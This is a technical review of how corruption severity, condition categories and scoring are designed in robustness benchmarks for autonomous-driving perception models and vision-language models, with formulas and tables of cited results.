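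### The measured difference between two pictures

The builder of a synthetic benchmark has both the clean image and the corrupted one, and can compute how much they differ using any of three common measures.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the pictures pixel by pixel. If MSE is the average squared difference between their pixel values, then

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

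in decibels. A higher PSNR means a smaller change.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small regions $x$ and $y$ at the same place in the two pictures:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of a region, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the two regions. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical regions score 1, so researchers often report $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ as the amount of damage.

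Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by passing them through a neural network trained on images and measuring the distance between the network's internal responses. The weights in this distance are fitted to people's judgments of which images look alike. A higher LPIPS means the two images differ more.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, computed all three for corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C, at all five levels, on everyday photographs from the COCO collection. Their values for level 3 of fog and two kinds of blur are:

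| Level 3 corruption | PSNR (dB) | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 12.3 | 0.193 | 0.311 |
| Motion blur | 20.2 | 0.038 | 0.364 |
| Gaussian blur | 22.9 | 0.015 | 0.402 |

Fog does the most damage by PSNR and SSIM, but the least by LPIPS. The PSNR values correspond to a typical change per pixel of about 62 out of 255 brightness steps for fog and 18 for Gaussian blur. Fog shifts almost every pixel toward white, while blur mostly changes edges and barely affects smooth areas such as road or sky. By PSNR, even level 1 fog (13.9) changes the image more than level 5 Gaussian blur (20.8).

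Becker and colleagues also found that the levels of a single corruption are unevenly spaced. For fog, PSNR falls by 1.0 decibel between levels 1 and 2 but by only 0.1 between levels 3 and 4. By PSNR, four of the 19 corruptions have at least one level that changes the picture less than the level below it. For example, level 3 of color saturation changes the picture less than level 2 by both PSNR (22.9 against 20.8) and LPIPS (0.083 against 0.187). If a model's accuracy rises from level 2 to level 3 of that corruption, the likely reason is that the picture is less distorted.

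Corruptions with the same name don't necessarily share a scale either. Becker and colleagues compared two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5. One was built to disrupt recognition in robustness tests, and the other to produce visible steps for research on image quality. Their levels differ in both appearance and measured strength. Across the programs in the study, level 3 ranged from barely measurable to severe.

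One possible fix is to define severity by the measured distance between clean images and their degraded copies. *Learning Ordinal Degradation Representations with Textual Priors for Diffusion-Based Blind Image Super-Resolution* (Liao, Weng and colleagues, 2026) does this for image restoration software. It uses the average LPIPS at each setting as the severity, because evenly spaced settings don't produce evenly spaced changes in appearance. A benchmark builder could use the same measurement to choose five fog settings with equal gaps in LPIPS.

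Equal gaps in LPIPS would still not be equal gaps in difficulty for a driving model. Suppose a traffic light covers 20 × 40 pixels of a 1,600 × 900 pixel street scene. Painting over the light hides it completely but changes less than 0.06 percent of the picture, so PSNR can't fall below about 32.6 decibels, whatever the new color. By this measure, spatter is the only one of the 19 corruptions measured by Becker and colleagues that is milder at level 1. They accordingly present their measurements as descriptions of the pictures, not as predictions of how hard a task will be.

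### Human judgment and human performance

Another way to space levels is to ask people how bad the pictures look. *DistortBench* (2026), a test of whether VLMs can identify image distortions, took 25 of its distortion types from KADID-10k, an older collection with five levels per type that were intended to be evenly spaced in perceived quality. Thirty raters then scored the pictures. The average ratings from level 1 to level 5 were 4.08, 3.52, 3.06, 2.50 and 2.01, so they fell by roughly half a point per level. These steps are much more regular than the PSNR steps for ImageNet-C's fog. For three of the 25 types, however, the average rating rose at least once as severity increased.

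Ratings of image quality don't measure danger. A strong green tint looks terrible but leaves a pedestrian easy to see, while a light blur may look acceptable but hide a distant cyclist. For driving, it would be better to base severity levels on how well people answer the benchmark's own questions. A builder could define level 1 as the strength at which people still answer 95 percent of them correctly, level 2 as 80 percent, and so on. Fog and blur at the same level would then be equally hard for people, and a model that did much worse on one of them would have a weakness that people don't share.

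Setting levels by human performance would be expensive because each level needs new participants or scenes. A person who has seen the clear photograph already knows how many cars are hidden in the fog. DriveBench, by Xie and colleagues, faced this problem when it tested people on a sample of only 15 of its 200 keyframes, and it reduced the chance that the same keyframe would appear under several corruptions. It used the results to compare people with models, not to set corruption strengths. People and models may also find different things difficult. A scale based on human performance helps judge whether a model falls short of a human driver, but it doesn't predict where the model will fail.

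### The performance drop of a reference model

A builder can also run one chosen model and define the levels by how much its score drops. Level 1 might be the corruption strength at which the model loses 10 percent of its clean score, with level 2 set at a 25 percent loss and level 3 at 50 percent. This method takes little effort, works for any corruption, and measures difficulty on the actual task. Level 3 fog and level 3 blur are then equally hard for that model by definition.

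When severity levels are set by a reference model's score loss, different corruptions at the same level are equally hard only for that model. Suppose level 2 is the point where the reference model loses a quarter of its score. Model A reaches it when visibility falls to 150 meters or blur reaches 20 pixels, and model B at 80 meters or 12 pixels. Level 2 therefore pairs light fog with heavy blur if A is the reference, but heavier fog with lighter blur if B is. A new model that shares A's weaknesses will seem equally sensitive to fog and blur on A's scale, but more sensitive to fog on B's. The scale also becomes outdated, since a corruption strong enough to halve today's reference score may hardly affect a model released two years later.

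The same severity level can affect a model differently depending on the type of noise. *SwordBench* (2026), a study of methods for steering image models, tests CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on ImageNet-C. CLIP's accuracy falls visibly from level 3 under Gaussian noise but only from level 4 under shot noise, the grain caused by the random arrival of light. On the COCO photographs, Becker and colleagues measured almost the same PSNR for the two noises at level 3, with 15.8 and 15.6 decibels. The images were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that similar pixel damage can have different effects on CLIP. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 because the object is often no longer recognizable.

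nuScenes-C requires that severity levels not destroy performance. This rule is a loose form of this anchor, and it also depends on which models the builders had in mind.

### Ordered levels are not matched levels

*AegisBench* checks the order of its severity levels automatically. For each corruption, Vinaykumar and Kamasani choose in advance a statistic and the direction it should move, using average brightness for low light, for example, and overall contrast for smoke. They average the statistic over a fixed set of 20 images and require the result to move in that direction from level 1 to 3. Eight of the nine corruptions pass. The exception is rain, where edge strength has no reliable direction because the streaks add sharp edges while the accompanying haze removes them. They instead define the rain levels by the number of streaks, at 120, 350 and 800 per million pixels.

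This test would catch a reversal like the one in color saturation, at least on average, though single images can still be out of order. It doesn't make the steps between levels even. For glare on water, the statistic is the share of the picture that is fully saturated. It rises from 1.2 to 1.8 to 19 percent, so the second step is about 26 times the first.

In the same study, two corruptions with similar measurements affect detection very differently. At level 3, smoke and dust have nearly equal contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), and each lets through about a quarter of the light. But on one of the two image collections, the detector YOLOv11 found 39 percent of the people in smoke and 6 percent in dust. The simulated dust is brown, has a different spatial pattern and includes coarse grain near the lens, and the contrast figure reflects none of these differences. Vinaykumar and Kamasani conclude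 that their statistic can order the levels of one corruption but can't equalize difficulty between two.

Even for a single corruption, the same severity level can mean different things in different datasets. In one pair of datasets, level 3 motion blur is 100 pixels long in a 4,000-pixel image and 16 pixels long in a 640-pixel image, which is the same fraction of the frame. But most people in both datasets fall within the same range of pixel sizes, so the blur is far longer relative to a person in the larger image.

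Hasan and Peng (2026) address this for crowd counting in *CrowdCC*. They express blur length as a multiple of the typical distance between neighboring heads in each image. A driving benchmark could similarly scale blur to the height of the nearest pedestrian. For rain and snow, Hasan and Peng keep contrast, brightness and color within the ranges they measured in photographs of real bad weather, and they review samples to confirm that the labeled heads are still visible.

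According to the paper, the light, moderate and high levels do not imply equal visual strength or equal difficulty across corruption types, despite this calibration. The results support this. Averaged over 26 models, four datasets and all three levels, blurring the distant part of the scene raised the counting error by 99 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for cast shadows.

### Why level 3 fog and level 3 blur don't average

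If a model scores 60 in level 3 fog and 40 in level 3 blur, it may be worse at handling blur, or the benchmark's builder may have chosen a stronger blur. The scores alone don't show which. An average over both corruptions has the same problem, because the builder's choice of strengths affects how much each corruption lowers the average.

That choice can decide which model comes first. The following accuracies, in percent, are invented.

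| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, 600 m | 80 | 80 |
| Fog, 300 m | 75 | 70 |
| Fog, 150 m | 70 | 55 |
| Fog, 50 m | 60 | 25 |
| Blur, level 1 | 75 | 80 |
| Blur, level 2 | 55 | 70 |
| Blur, level 3 | 35 | 60 |

With fog levels set at 600, 300 and 150 meters of visibility, model A averages 65 over all six tests and model B averages 69. With levels at 300, 150 and 50 meters, A averages 62 and B averages 60. The choice of levels changes which model ranks higher, even though both sets are properly ordered and the models are the same.

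Dividing a model's errors by those of a reference model, as Hendrycks and Dietterich did with AlexNet, reduces this problem. But the scores then also depend on the reference model's particular strengths and weaknesses, so a different reference could produce a different ranking. Hasan and Peng use CSRNet, a crowd-counting network, as their reference, and Beemelmanns and colleagues compare their detectors with another detector, BEVFusion.

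An average across severity levels is meaningful once the benchmark's builder states what makes the levels equivalent. They might be equally hard for people or equally damaging to a named model. Alternatively, the average might weight each condition by how often a car will meet it. If an operator's cars spend 40 hours a year in fog with 300 meters of visibility and two hours in fog with 50 meters, the operator could weight those levels 20 to 1. The weighted average would estimate the model's accuracy across that operator's fog, but it would barely reflect accuracy in the two hours when an error is most likely.

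## How are the weather, lighting and object categories chosen?

Benchmark builders take their weather, lighting and object categories mainly from earlier benchmarks, descriptions of an operational design domain (ODD), records of failures, and what the base dataset supports. If a benchmark has no category for wet roads or low sun, its scores won't show a model's weakness in those conditions.

Copying an earlier list is the easiest method, and it keeps results comparable. *RoboBEV* (2023), an earlier paper on Xie and colleagues' nuScenes-C, lists eight corruptions. *RESBev* (2026), which presents a method for making overhead-view models more robust, reuses that protocol and its three levels. Six of its ten types come from the older list, and three are adversarial attacks, which are changes computed to mislead a model. But copying also repeats the earlier list's gaps. *RoboBEV* simulates bright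 light, darkness, fog and snow but not rain, and *RESBev* has no rain either.

A benchmark's categories can be taken from a description of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. The international standard ISO 34503 sorts these conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other road users). Builders who work through such a list will notice what their benchmark leaves out, but the list doesn't show which conditions are hard for a camera.

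Records of past failures can help in choosing categories. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, include misaligned sensors as a category and note that the team behind one driving dataset had to recalibrate its sensors almost every day. Crash reports could also supply categories, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. But these reports cover only failures that have already happened, and most involve human drivers, who are unlikely to make some of the mistakes a model might, such as taking a picture on the back of a bus for a person.

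Benchmark designers then drop any categories that the base dataset can't support. Dong and colleagues defined 27 types of corruption but applied only 24 to KITTI, a German driving dataset, because it has labels only for the area in front of the car and lacks the position and time data that two of the types need.

### Twenty-seven corruptions in five groups

The suite by Dong and colleagues tests detectors that use cameras, LiDAR or both. Each type has five ordered levels, which gives 135 settings.

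| Group | Types | Number | Number that apply to camera-only detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight | 4 | 4 |
| Sensor | seven LiDAR faults, three kinds of camera noise | 10 | 3 |
| Motion | errors in correcting for the car's own movement, fast-moving objects, motion blur | 3 | 2 |
| Object | five kinds of missing or noisy LiDAR points, plus shear, scaling and rotation of objects | 8 | 3 |
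| Alignment | camera and LiDAR out of step in space or time | 2 | 0 |

Only 12 of the 27 types are relevant to a VLM that receives only camera images. Dong and colleagues average over all the types they test, so each group's weight in the summary score depends on how many types it contains, not on road conditions. For a detector with both sensors, the ten sensor faults together count two and a half times as much as the four kinds of weather.

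Later benchmarks have drawn on the suite. Its five LiDAR snowfall rates are 0.20, 0.73, 1.5625, 3.125 and 7.29, and RoboDriveBench uses the first, third and fifth. RoboDriveBench's fog values and gray masks match in the same way, so these settings probably come from the suite.

Dong and colleagues used the suite to make three benchmarks, one of which has the same name, nuScenes-C, as a different benchmark by Xie and colleagues. Dong's version has more corruption types and severity levels, and it corrupts LiDAR data as well as camera images. Only Dong's version includes rain, and only Xie's has a separate type for darkness. Two scores reported on "nuScenes-C" may therefore not be comparable.

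### Weather

Rain, snow and fog change the whole image, and rain and snow also change the road. Most suites model only the change to the image. A typical snow filter adds flakes to the air but leaves the asphalt black and the lane markings visible, although settled snow would hide the markings, the curb and perhaps the stop line. *Robo3D* (2023), a LiDAR benchmark, is an exception because its eight corruptions include wet ground.

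The road surface can also change the right answer. Under the earlier assumptions, a car traveling at 50 km/h stops in 40 meters on a wet road. On packed snow, where braking may slow it by only 2 meters per second each second, it needs 69 meters. So the answer to "Can the car stop before the truck 50 meters ahead?" is yes on wet asphalt and no on packed snow. A benchmark that adds only snowflakes would keep the answer "yes" at every level.

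The choice of weather types can change a score considerably. On Dong's nuScenes-C, the camera-only detector BEVFormer scored 41.7 on clean images. Averaged over the five severity levels, it scored 5.7 in snow, 25.0 in rain, 32.8 in fog and 41.7 in strong sunlight. The average of the four is 26.3, but without snow it would be 33.1. The levels of the four types are not equally strong, so these figures don't show that snow is the most dangerous weather for BEVFormer.

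### Lighting

Rain can fall by day or at night, so lighting needs its own categories. Dong and colleagues instead classify strong sunlight as weather and low-light camera noise as a sensor fault. Their camera filters for snow and rain also reduce brightness by 30 percent, but the suite has no separate type for darkness.

Darkness affects the whole picture, and a builder can measure it in stops. Glare, shadows and reflections affect only parts of it, so their position matters, as with the glare overlay described earlier. Position may explain why strong sunlight had no effect on BEVFormer's score. The program draws a sun 30 to 70 pixels in size on an image 1,600 pixels wide, and the five levels differ only in that size. A sun this small will rarely cover an object the detector needs to find.

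Shadows can hide objects or be mistaken for them. A pedestrian in the shade of a bridge may nearly disappear in an otherwise bright scene, and the shadow of a pole may look like a lane line. A benchmark could grade severity by the ratio of sunlit to shaded brightness, but a faint shadow along a lane marking may cause more errors than a dark one on the sidewalk.

Reflections can also add false evidence. At night, a wet road may show a second red light below the real one, and a shop window may show a car that is on the other side of the street. Shadows and reflections depend on the shape of the scene, so they are easier to vary in a simulator than in a photograph.

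### What makes an object more severe?

An editor can add, remove, replace or partly hide an object, or give it an unusual shape. The benchmark's builder can raise fog density step by step, but there are no intermediate levels between a pedestrian being absent and present. To make ordered levels for objects, the builder has to choose a property of the object to rank scenes by, and different properties can rank the same scenes in opposite orders.

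Distance is the most obvious candidate. The table below is for a pedestrian 1.7 meters tall, standing in the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The image heights are calculated using a focal length of about 1,270 pixels, close to that of the front camera in nuScenes.

| Distance | Height in the image | Time until the car arrives | Room left if the car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 27 pixels | 5.8 s | 40 m |
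| 60 m | 36 pixels | 4.3 s | 20 m |
| 40 m | 54 pixels | 2.9 s | none |
| 20 m | 108 pixels | 1.4 s | cannot stop in time |

The pedestrian at 80 meters is the hardest to see because they are the smallest, but a mistake about the pedestrian at 20 meters would have the worst consequences. A model's accuracy could therefore rise from one row to the next while its mistakes became more dangerous.

Changing the physical size of objects creates a different problem, because a camera-only detector estimates distance partly from how large an object looks. A car at 50 meters that becomes 20 percent larger in the picture looks like a normal car at about 42 meters, so the detector may put it in the wrong place even though its estimate is reasonable given the image. When Dong and colleagues scaled objects by 4 to 20 percent, the score of the camera-only detector BEVFormer fell from 41.7 to 17.6. The LiDAR-only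 detector SSN, which receives measured distances, lost less than one point under the same type of change.

Occlusion is naturally measured as the percentage of the object that is hidden, but this doesn't show which part is hidden. Covering half of a pedestrian may leave the head and shoulders in view, while covering a much smaller part of a car can hide the turn signal that the question is about. At 100 percent, the model again has to report something nobody can see in order to match the label.

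Rarity is harder to measure. Benchmark builders can count how often an object appears in the base dataset, but the relevant count is how often it appeared in the model's training data, which outsiders rarely know for a commercial VLM. Kangaroos, for example, are absent from the streets of Boston but common in photographs on the web.

The last candidate is hazard, which *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured by asking two annotators to rate each scene from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (severe). The rating combines how likely a collision is in the near future with how bad it would be, assuming a reasonable human driver. Scenes averaging 4 or more form a high-risk group, which contains about 1,600 of the benchmark's 6,650 questions.

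GPT-4.1 scored 64.8 on all questions and 71.8 on the high-risk ones. Its score for choosing the best action rose more, from 57.0 to 71.8. Some smaller models did worse in high-risk scenes. For example, LLaVA 7B's score fell from 45.0 to 35.4.

The right action may be easier to guess in dangerous scenes. Under the annotators' rules, a level 4 scene requires an immediate safety action, such as braking or yielding, so "drive straight" is seldom correct. The objects that create the danger also tend to be close, so they appear large in the image. A hazard rating shows which mistakes matter most, but the results for GPT-4.1 suggest that it is a poor measure of difficulty. A benchmark builder could record hazard and visibility separately for each scene, so that readers can find scenes that are both dangerous and hard to see.

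### Hazards sorted by the response they require

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun et al., 2026) bases its object categories on how the vehicle must respond to them. The car may have to stop for a stationary van that blocks the lane, yield to one in the middle of an intersection, or carefully pass one with room beside it. "Van" would therefore be a poor category for testing a planner. The paper defines 21 tasks in six safety families, and each task specifies which scenes are suitable, what to insert and where, and which responses are acceptable.

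Pairing each of 850 nuScenes scenes with all 21 tasks made 17,850 combinations. A VLM filtered out those where the scene did not suit the task, leaving 3,446, or 19.3 percent. An image editor then inserted the hazards, and a VLM reviewed the results, which left 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes.

| Safety family | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Sudden emergence | 25.6% |
| Bypass and gap conflict | 25.0% |
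| Lane blockage | 19.8% |
| Road-surface hazard | 17.0% |
| Intersection conflict | 9.1% |
| Signal and rule conflict | 3.6% |

People inspected 168 of ExceptionDrive's approved pairs and accepted 163. At that rate, about 95 of the 3,181 pairs would be flawed. Signal and rule conflicts are scarce because they need particular intersections and traffic lights, so the mix partly reflects which scenes nuScenes contains. ExceptionDrive is not graded, because each hazard has a single setting.

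The path of the recorded car is no longer a valid reference after the edit, because it may run straight through the new hazard. Luo and colleagues instead mark a hazard region on the ground and trace the area that the car would cover along its planned path. For scene $i$, $u_i$ is 1 if that area touches the hazard region and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest distance between the two is $d_i$, and the required clearance is $d_{\text{safe}}$. The unsafe rate is the average of $u_i$, and the main safety score, called hazard clearance compliance (HCC), is

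$$\mathrm{HCC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-u_i)\,\min\left(\frac{d_i}{d_{\text{safe}}},\,1\right)$$

A second score, hazard proximity response (HPR), also penalizes a path that swings wider than necessary:

$$\mathrm{HPR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-u_i)\,\frac{d_{\text{safe}}}{|d_i-d_{\text{safe}}|+d_{\text{safe}}}$$

Suppose the required clearance is 1 meter. A path that passes the hazard at 0.5 meters gets an HCC of 0.5 and an HPR of 0.67. At 1 meter, both scores are 1. At 3 meters, HCC is still 1 but HPR falls to 0.33. A path through the hazard region gets 0 on both.

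Luo and colleagues tested seven planners. In the table, path shift is the average distance between the paths planned with and without the hazard. The last column, calculated from their figures, divides HCC by the share of paths that stayed out of the hazard region. It shows how much of the required clearance those paths kept on average, with each path capped at 100 percent.

| Planner | Unsafe rate | HCC | Path shift | Clearance kept by paths outside the region |
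|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 1.57 m | 96% |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 2.20 m | 93% |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.68 m | 91% |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 1.68 m | 70% |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 1.97 m | 57% |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 1.40 m | 57% |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 1.25 m | 62% |

Every planner entered the hazard region in more than 78 percent of the scenes. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most but was not the safest, so a larger change of path does not necessarily make a planner safer. ST-P3, a 2022 planner without a language model, had the best result.

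These scores don't distinguish detecting a hazard from planning a short path. A planner that tends to plan slow driving will stop short of some hazards it hasn't detected. A useful control would measure how often the path planned for the original scene crosses the same region. If ST-P3's original paths also stayed out of that region 20 percent of the time, detecting the hazard would have barely improved its score.

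Only some planners' scores varied much across the six families. ST-P3's HCC ranged from 17.5 percent for bypass and gap conflicts to 24.8 percent for intersection conflicts. Impromptu VLA's scores were all within 2.5 points of each other, which suggests a general failure to avoid hazards more than a weakness in one kind of situation.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a written warning helps a VLM choose a strategy, such as slowing down or yielding. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose an acceptable strategy in 51.9 percent of cases by itself, and in 70.7 percent when another VLM gave it a short record of whether there was a hazard, its type and what to do about it. The share of answers that were not cautious enough fell from 45.5 to 29.2 percent. The VLM that wrote the warnings had the benchmark's list of risk definitions, though not the correct task for each scene, so some of the gain may come from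 knowing in advance what kinds of hazard to look for.

### Grading the scene or grading the question

Some benchmarks arrange their questions in levels without altering the scenes. Li, Tian and colleagues present VLADBench in *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving*. It has about 12,000 questions on 5,000 scenes from 12 datasets. The questions are divided into five domains, 11 aspects and 29 tasks, starting with traffic signs and ending with decisions and planned paths. Drive-P2D has three levels of questions, about objects, the scene and the driving decision.

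Both benchmarks include questions about weather and lighting, such as whether it is raining, but neither shows the same street in increasingly heavy rain. GPT-4.1 scored 92.5 on the weather and lighting questions in Drive-P2D, so it can usually name the conditions, but the score doesn't measure whether it can find a pedestrian in them. It scored only 46.4 on special features of the scene, such as roadworks or an accident.

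Higher-level questions are not reliably harder for models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the highest overall score of the models tested on VLADBench, at 61.0. It scored 70.8 on traffic signals and road markings, but only 47.9 on how signs, lights and lanes relate to one another. On the supposedly more advanced task of reasoning about its own vehicle's actions, it scored 67.3. Tang and colleagues also found mostly weak correlations between the tasks in Drive-P2D, so a model's score on objects is a poor predictor of its score on decisions.

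A benchmark can ask an object question, a scene question and a decision question about the same street at every fog level. If the model still finds a pedestrian but no longer recommends braking, the failure is in its decision, but if it stops finding the pedestrian first, the fog has probably hidden the evidence it needed.

### Rain at night and other combinations

Real conditions often occur together. Suppose a builder wants to cover four kinds of weather, three kinds of lighting and five classes of object, each at three levels. One combined test picks a type and a level from each of the three, so the number of combinations is

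$$(4\cdot 3)\times(3\cdot 3)\times(5\cdot 3) = 4\cdot 3\cdot 5\cdot 27 = 1{,}620$$

The benchmark would need 324,000 perturbed scenes to cover every combination with 200 scenes each. Most suites instead vary one factor at a time, which takes 12 + 9 + 15 = 36 settings, or 7,200 scenes.

Testing each factor separately takes fewer tests, but it can't detect interactions, where two factors together lower accuracy by more or less than their separate effects would suggest. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly on clean images, 80 percent in rain and 75 percent at night. If the losses add up, its accuracy in rain at night is 65 percent. But headlights reflect off wet asphalt and light up the raindrops, so the true figure might be 40 percent, an extra loss of 25 points that the separate results for rain and night would not reveal.

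A few experiments do combine factors. Dong and colleagues added noise to both the camera and the LiDAR at once for Focals Conv, a detector that uses both. Its accuracy fell further than with noise in only one sensor, to below that of detectors that use only LiDAR. *MSC-Bench* (2025), which tests similar detectors with 16 types of corruption, includes pairs such as a failed camera with LiDAR data altered to resemble another sensor's. This pair greatly reduced accuracy, but so did the altered LiDAR data alone, while a failed camera alone had little effect. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that the two factors interact.

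Pairwise covering designs, which software testers use to find faults, are a way to look for harmful combinations with fewer tests. They include every pair of settings at least once but not every combination of three. In this example, the builder can draw a grid with the 15 object settings as rows and the 12 weather settings as columns, and assign one of the nine lighting settings to each cell. If the lighting settings rotate from cell to cell, each one appears in every row and every column. The 180 cells then cover every pair using one-ninth of the 1,620 possible combinations.

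The builder has to leave out physically impossible pairs, such as strong sunlight at night. If accuracy is low when heavy rain, darkness and a distant cyclist are combined, any two of the three may be responsible, or all three together. Software testers can often find the cause by rerunning a failed test with one setting changed, but a VLM's accuracy varies from scene to scene, so a benchmark builder needs many scenes for each comparison.

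A covering design is therefore best for finding suspicious pairs of conditions, which the builder can then test in full. For rain and darkness at three levels each, a full test has nine combinations, six settings with only rain or only darkness, and a clean baseline. At 200 scenes per setting, these 16 settings require 3,200 scenes. The results show how quickly accuracy falls as rain gets heavier and whether it falls faster in the dark.

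## How are the answers scored?

A program, a person or another model first scores each answer. The benchmark's builder then combines the scores for clean and perturbed scenes into a measure of robustness. Choices at either step can change which model ranks highest.

### Multiple-choice and numerical answers

A program can score a multiple-choice answer by checking whether it matches the correct option. Accuracy is the share of answers that match. Li and colleagues chose closed questions for VLADBench because they thought open-ended questions about coarse tasks were not enough for complex driving scenes.

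Guessing inflates accuracy. With four options, a model that picks at random gets about 25 percent right. If $A$ is a model's accuracy and $g$ is the accuracy of guessing, then

$$A' = \frac{A-g}{1-g}$$

is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect model. Suppose fog lowers one model's accuracy from 85 to 55 percent and another's from 30 to 25 percent. The first model falls from 0.80 to 0.40 on this scale, and the second from 0.07 to 0. The second lost only 5 points, but it had almost no ability to lose and now does no better than chance.

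Guessing raises scores even more if one answer is very common. In the data behind DriveBench, "Going Straight" was the correct answer to 78.6 percent of the questions about the car's own next movement, so Xie and colleagues rebalanced them.

Numerical answers need a tolerance. STRIDE-QA Bench, one of the four question sets that Mammen and colleagues used, accepts a distance within 25 percent of the true value and a heading within 10 degrees. For a pedestrian 40 meters away, it therefore gives full marks to any answer from 30 to 50 meters, even though some of these errors are more dangerous than others. Under the earlier braking assumptions, a car going 50 km/h needs all 40 meters to stop, so an answer of 50 would be dangerous, while an answer of 30 would be harmless.

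Strict scoring can also make robustness impossible to measure, because a model that scores zero on clean images can't score lower when fog is added. *Towards Safe Mobility* (2026) asked models to locate several road users in images from roadside cameras. Several strong models had an F1 score, which penalizes both missed objects and false finds, of 0.0. According to the paper, the road users were often so small in the image that a slight error in position counted as a miss.

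### Free text

ROUGE (developed for summarization), BLEU (translation) and CIDEr (image captioning) compare an answer with reference texts by counting shared words or phrases. For example, if the reference is "The car should slow down because a pedestrian is crossing," an answer gets credit for containing phrases such as "slow down" or "a pedestrian is crossing."

| Answer | Reference words it contains | Its word pairs that occur in the reference | Right advice? |
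|---|---|---|---|
| "The car should not slow down because a pedestrian is crossing." | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | no |
| "Brake, someone is on the crosswalk." | 2 of 10 | 0 of 5 | yes |

The real measures are more elaborate, but they share this weakness. One added "not" reverses the advice and barely changes the overlap.

Many benchmarks therefore use a language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and returns a score. Xie and colleagues argue that such scores reveal little without a rubric for the specific task, which lists what earns points. For the question above, a rubric might give 50 points for the right action, 30 for naming the pedestrian as the reason and 20 for saying where the pedestrian is, with no points at all for dangerous advice. Without a rubric, a judge may give a high score to a fluent answer that would suit almost any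 street. DriveBench also includes a second version of the score, for which the judge receives context about the scene.

A judge's mistakes can hide part of a decline. Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is 80 percent on clean images, the measured accuracy is

$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.20 = 0.80$$

If thick fog lowers the true accuracy to 40 percent, the measured accuracy is $0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.20 = 0.50$, so the true drop of 40 points is measured as 30 points. Any drop shrinks by the same factor, $0.95 - 0.20 = 0.75$, as long as the judge makes mistakes at the same rates at every severity level. A builder can estimate those rates by having people score a sample of answers from each level.

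Scores from different judges aren't interchangeable either. *Towards Safe Mobility* follows each dataset's own practice, using Lingo-Judge for LingoQA and GPT-based scoring for CODA-LM and OmniDrive. A score of 60 on one dataset may represent better or worse answers than a 60 on another.

### The Unstructured Scene Benchmark

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) use both multiple-choice questions and written answers that are judged in *Unstructured Scene Benchmark (USB)*. Their scenes come from the *Impromptu VLA* (2025) dataset, which contains more than 80,000 video clips selected from over two million in eight public datasets. The clips cover four categories of unstructured scene, including roads with unclear boundaries.

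Zheng and colleagues arranged the samples into six synchronized camera views and added information about the vehicle's state. They applied 20 perturbations to each scene, covering lighting, weather, sensor reliability and occlusion. According to Mammen and colleagues, who copied the procedure, USB draws the strengths of the perturbations at random, so it is not graded.

Zheng and colleagues turned six closed questions from the original data into templates for traffic decisions that combine a set of choices with a free-text response in a prescribed form. A program scores the choices by exact match, and the overall score weights the questions by importance, as ranked by experts, who put planning first. A language model grades the free text on several dimensions, using custom prompts.

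Weighting can change which model wins. If $A_k$ is the accuracy on task $k$ and $w_k$ its weight, the weighted accuracy is

$$A_w = \frac{\sum_k w_k A_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose one model scores 90 percent on perception and 50 on planning, while another scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, the first model leads by 70 to 62.5. If planning counts three times as much as perception, the second leads by about 64 to 60. Giving planning more weight is reasonable for driving, and Tang and colleagues also criticize existing metrics for overemphasizing perception. But when experts rank planning above perception, their ranking doesn't show how much more it matters. In this example, the second model leads only if planning counts more than twice as much, so the method of converting ranks to weights can decide the result.

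Zheng and colleagues tested seven open-source VLMs on multiple-choice accuracy, the coherence of their reasoning, how faithful their explanations were to the images, and how well these held up under the perturbations. Mammen and colleagues cite USB and DriveBench as evidence that VLMs can still give plausible answers when the images are degraded. This is a reason to report accuracy and explanation scores separately, since a judge can award points for a plausible explanation even when the chosen action is wrong.

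### Planned paths and invalid outputs

For a planned path, the most common score is the L2 error, the straight-line distance between the car's planned position $\hat{p}_t$ and its recorded position $p_t$. RoboDriveBench averages it over the positions one, two and three seconds ahead:

$$L2 = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{t=1}^{3}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t\rVert$$

One of the planners it tests is DriveVLM, which *RoboDriveVLM* rebuilt from its published description. On clean scenes, its errors at the three times were 0.34, 0.67 and 1.07 meters, averaging 0.69. In hard snow, they were 0.43, 0.89 and 1.43 meters, averaging 0.92. The other common score is the collision rate, the percentage of planned paths that would hit something.

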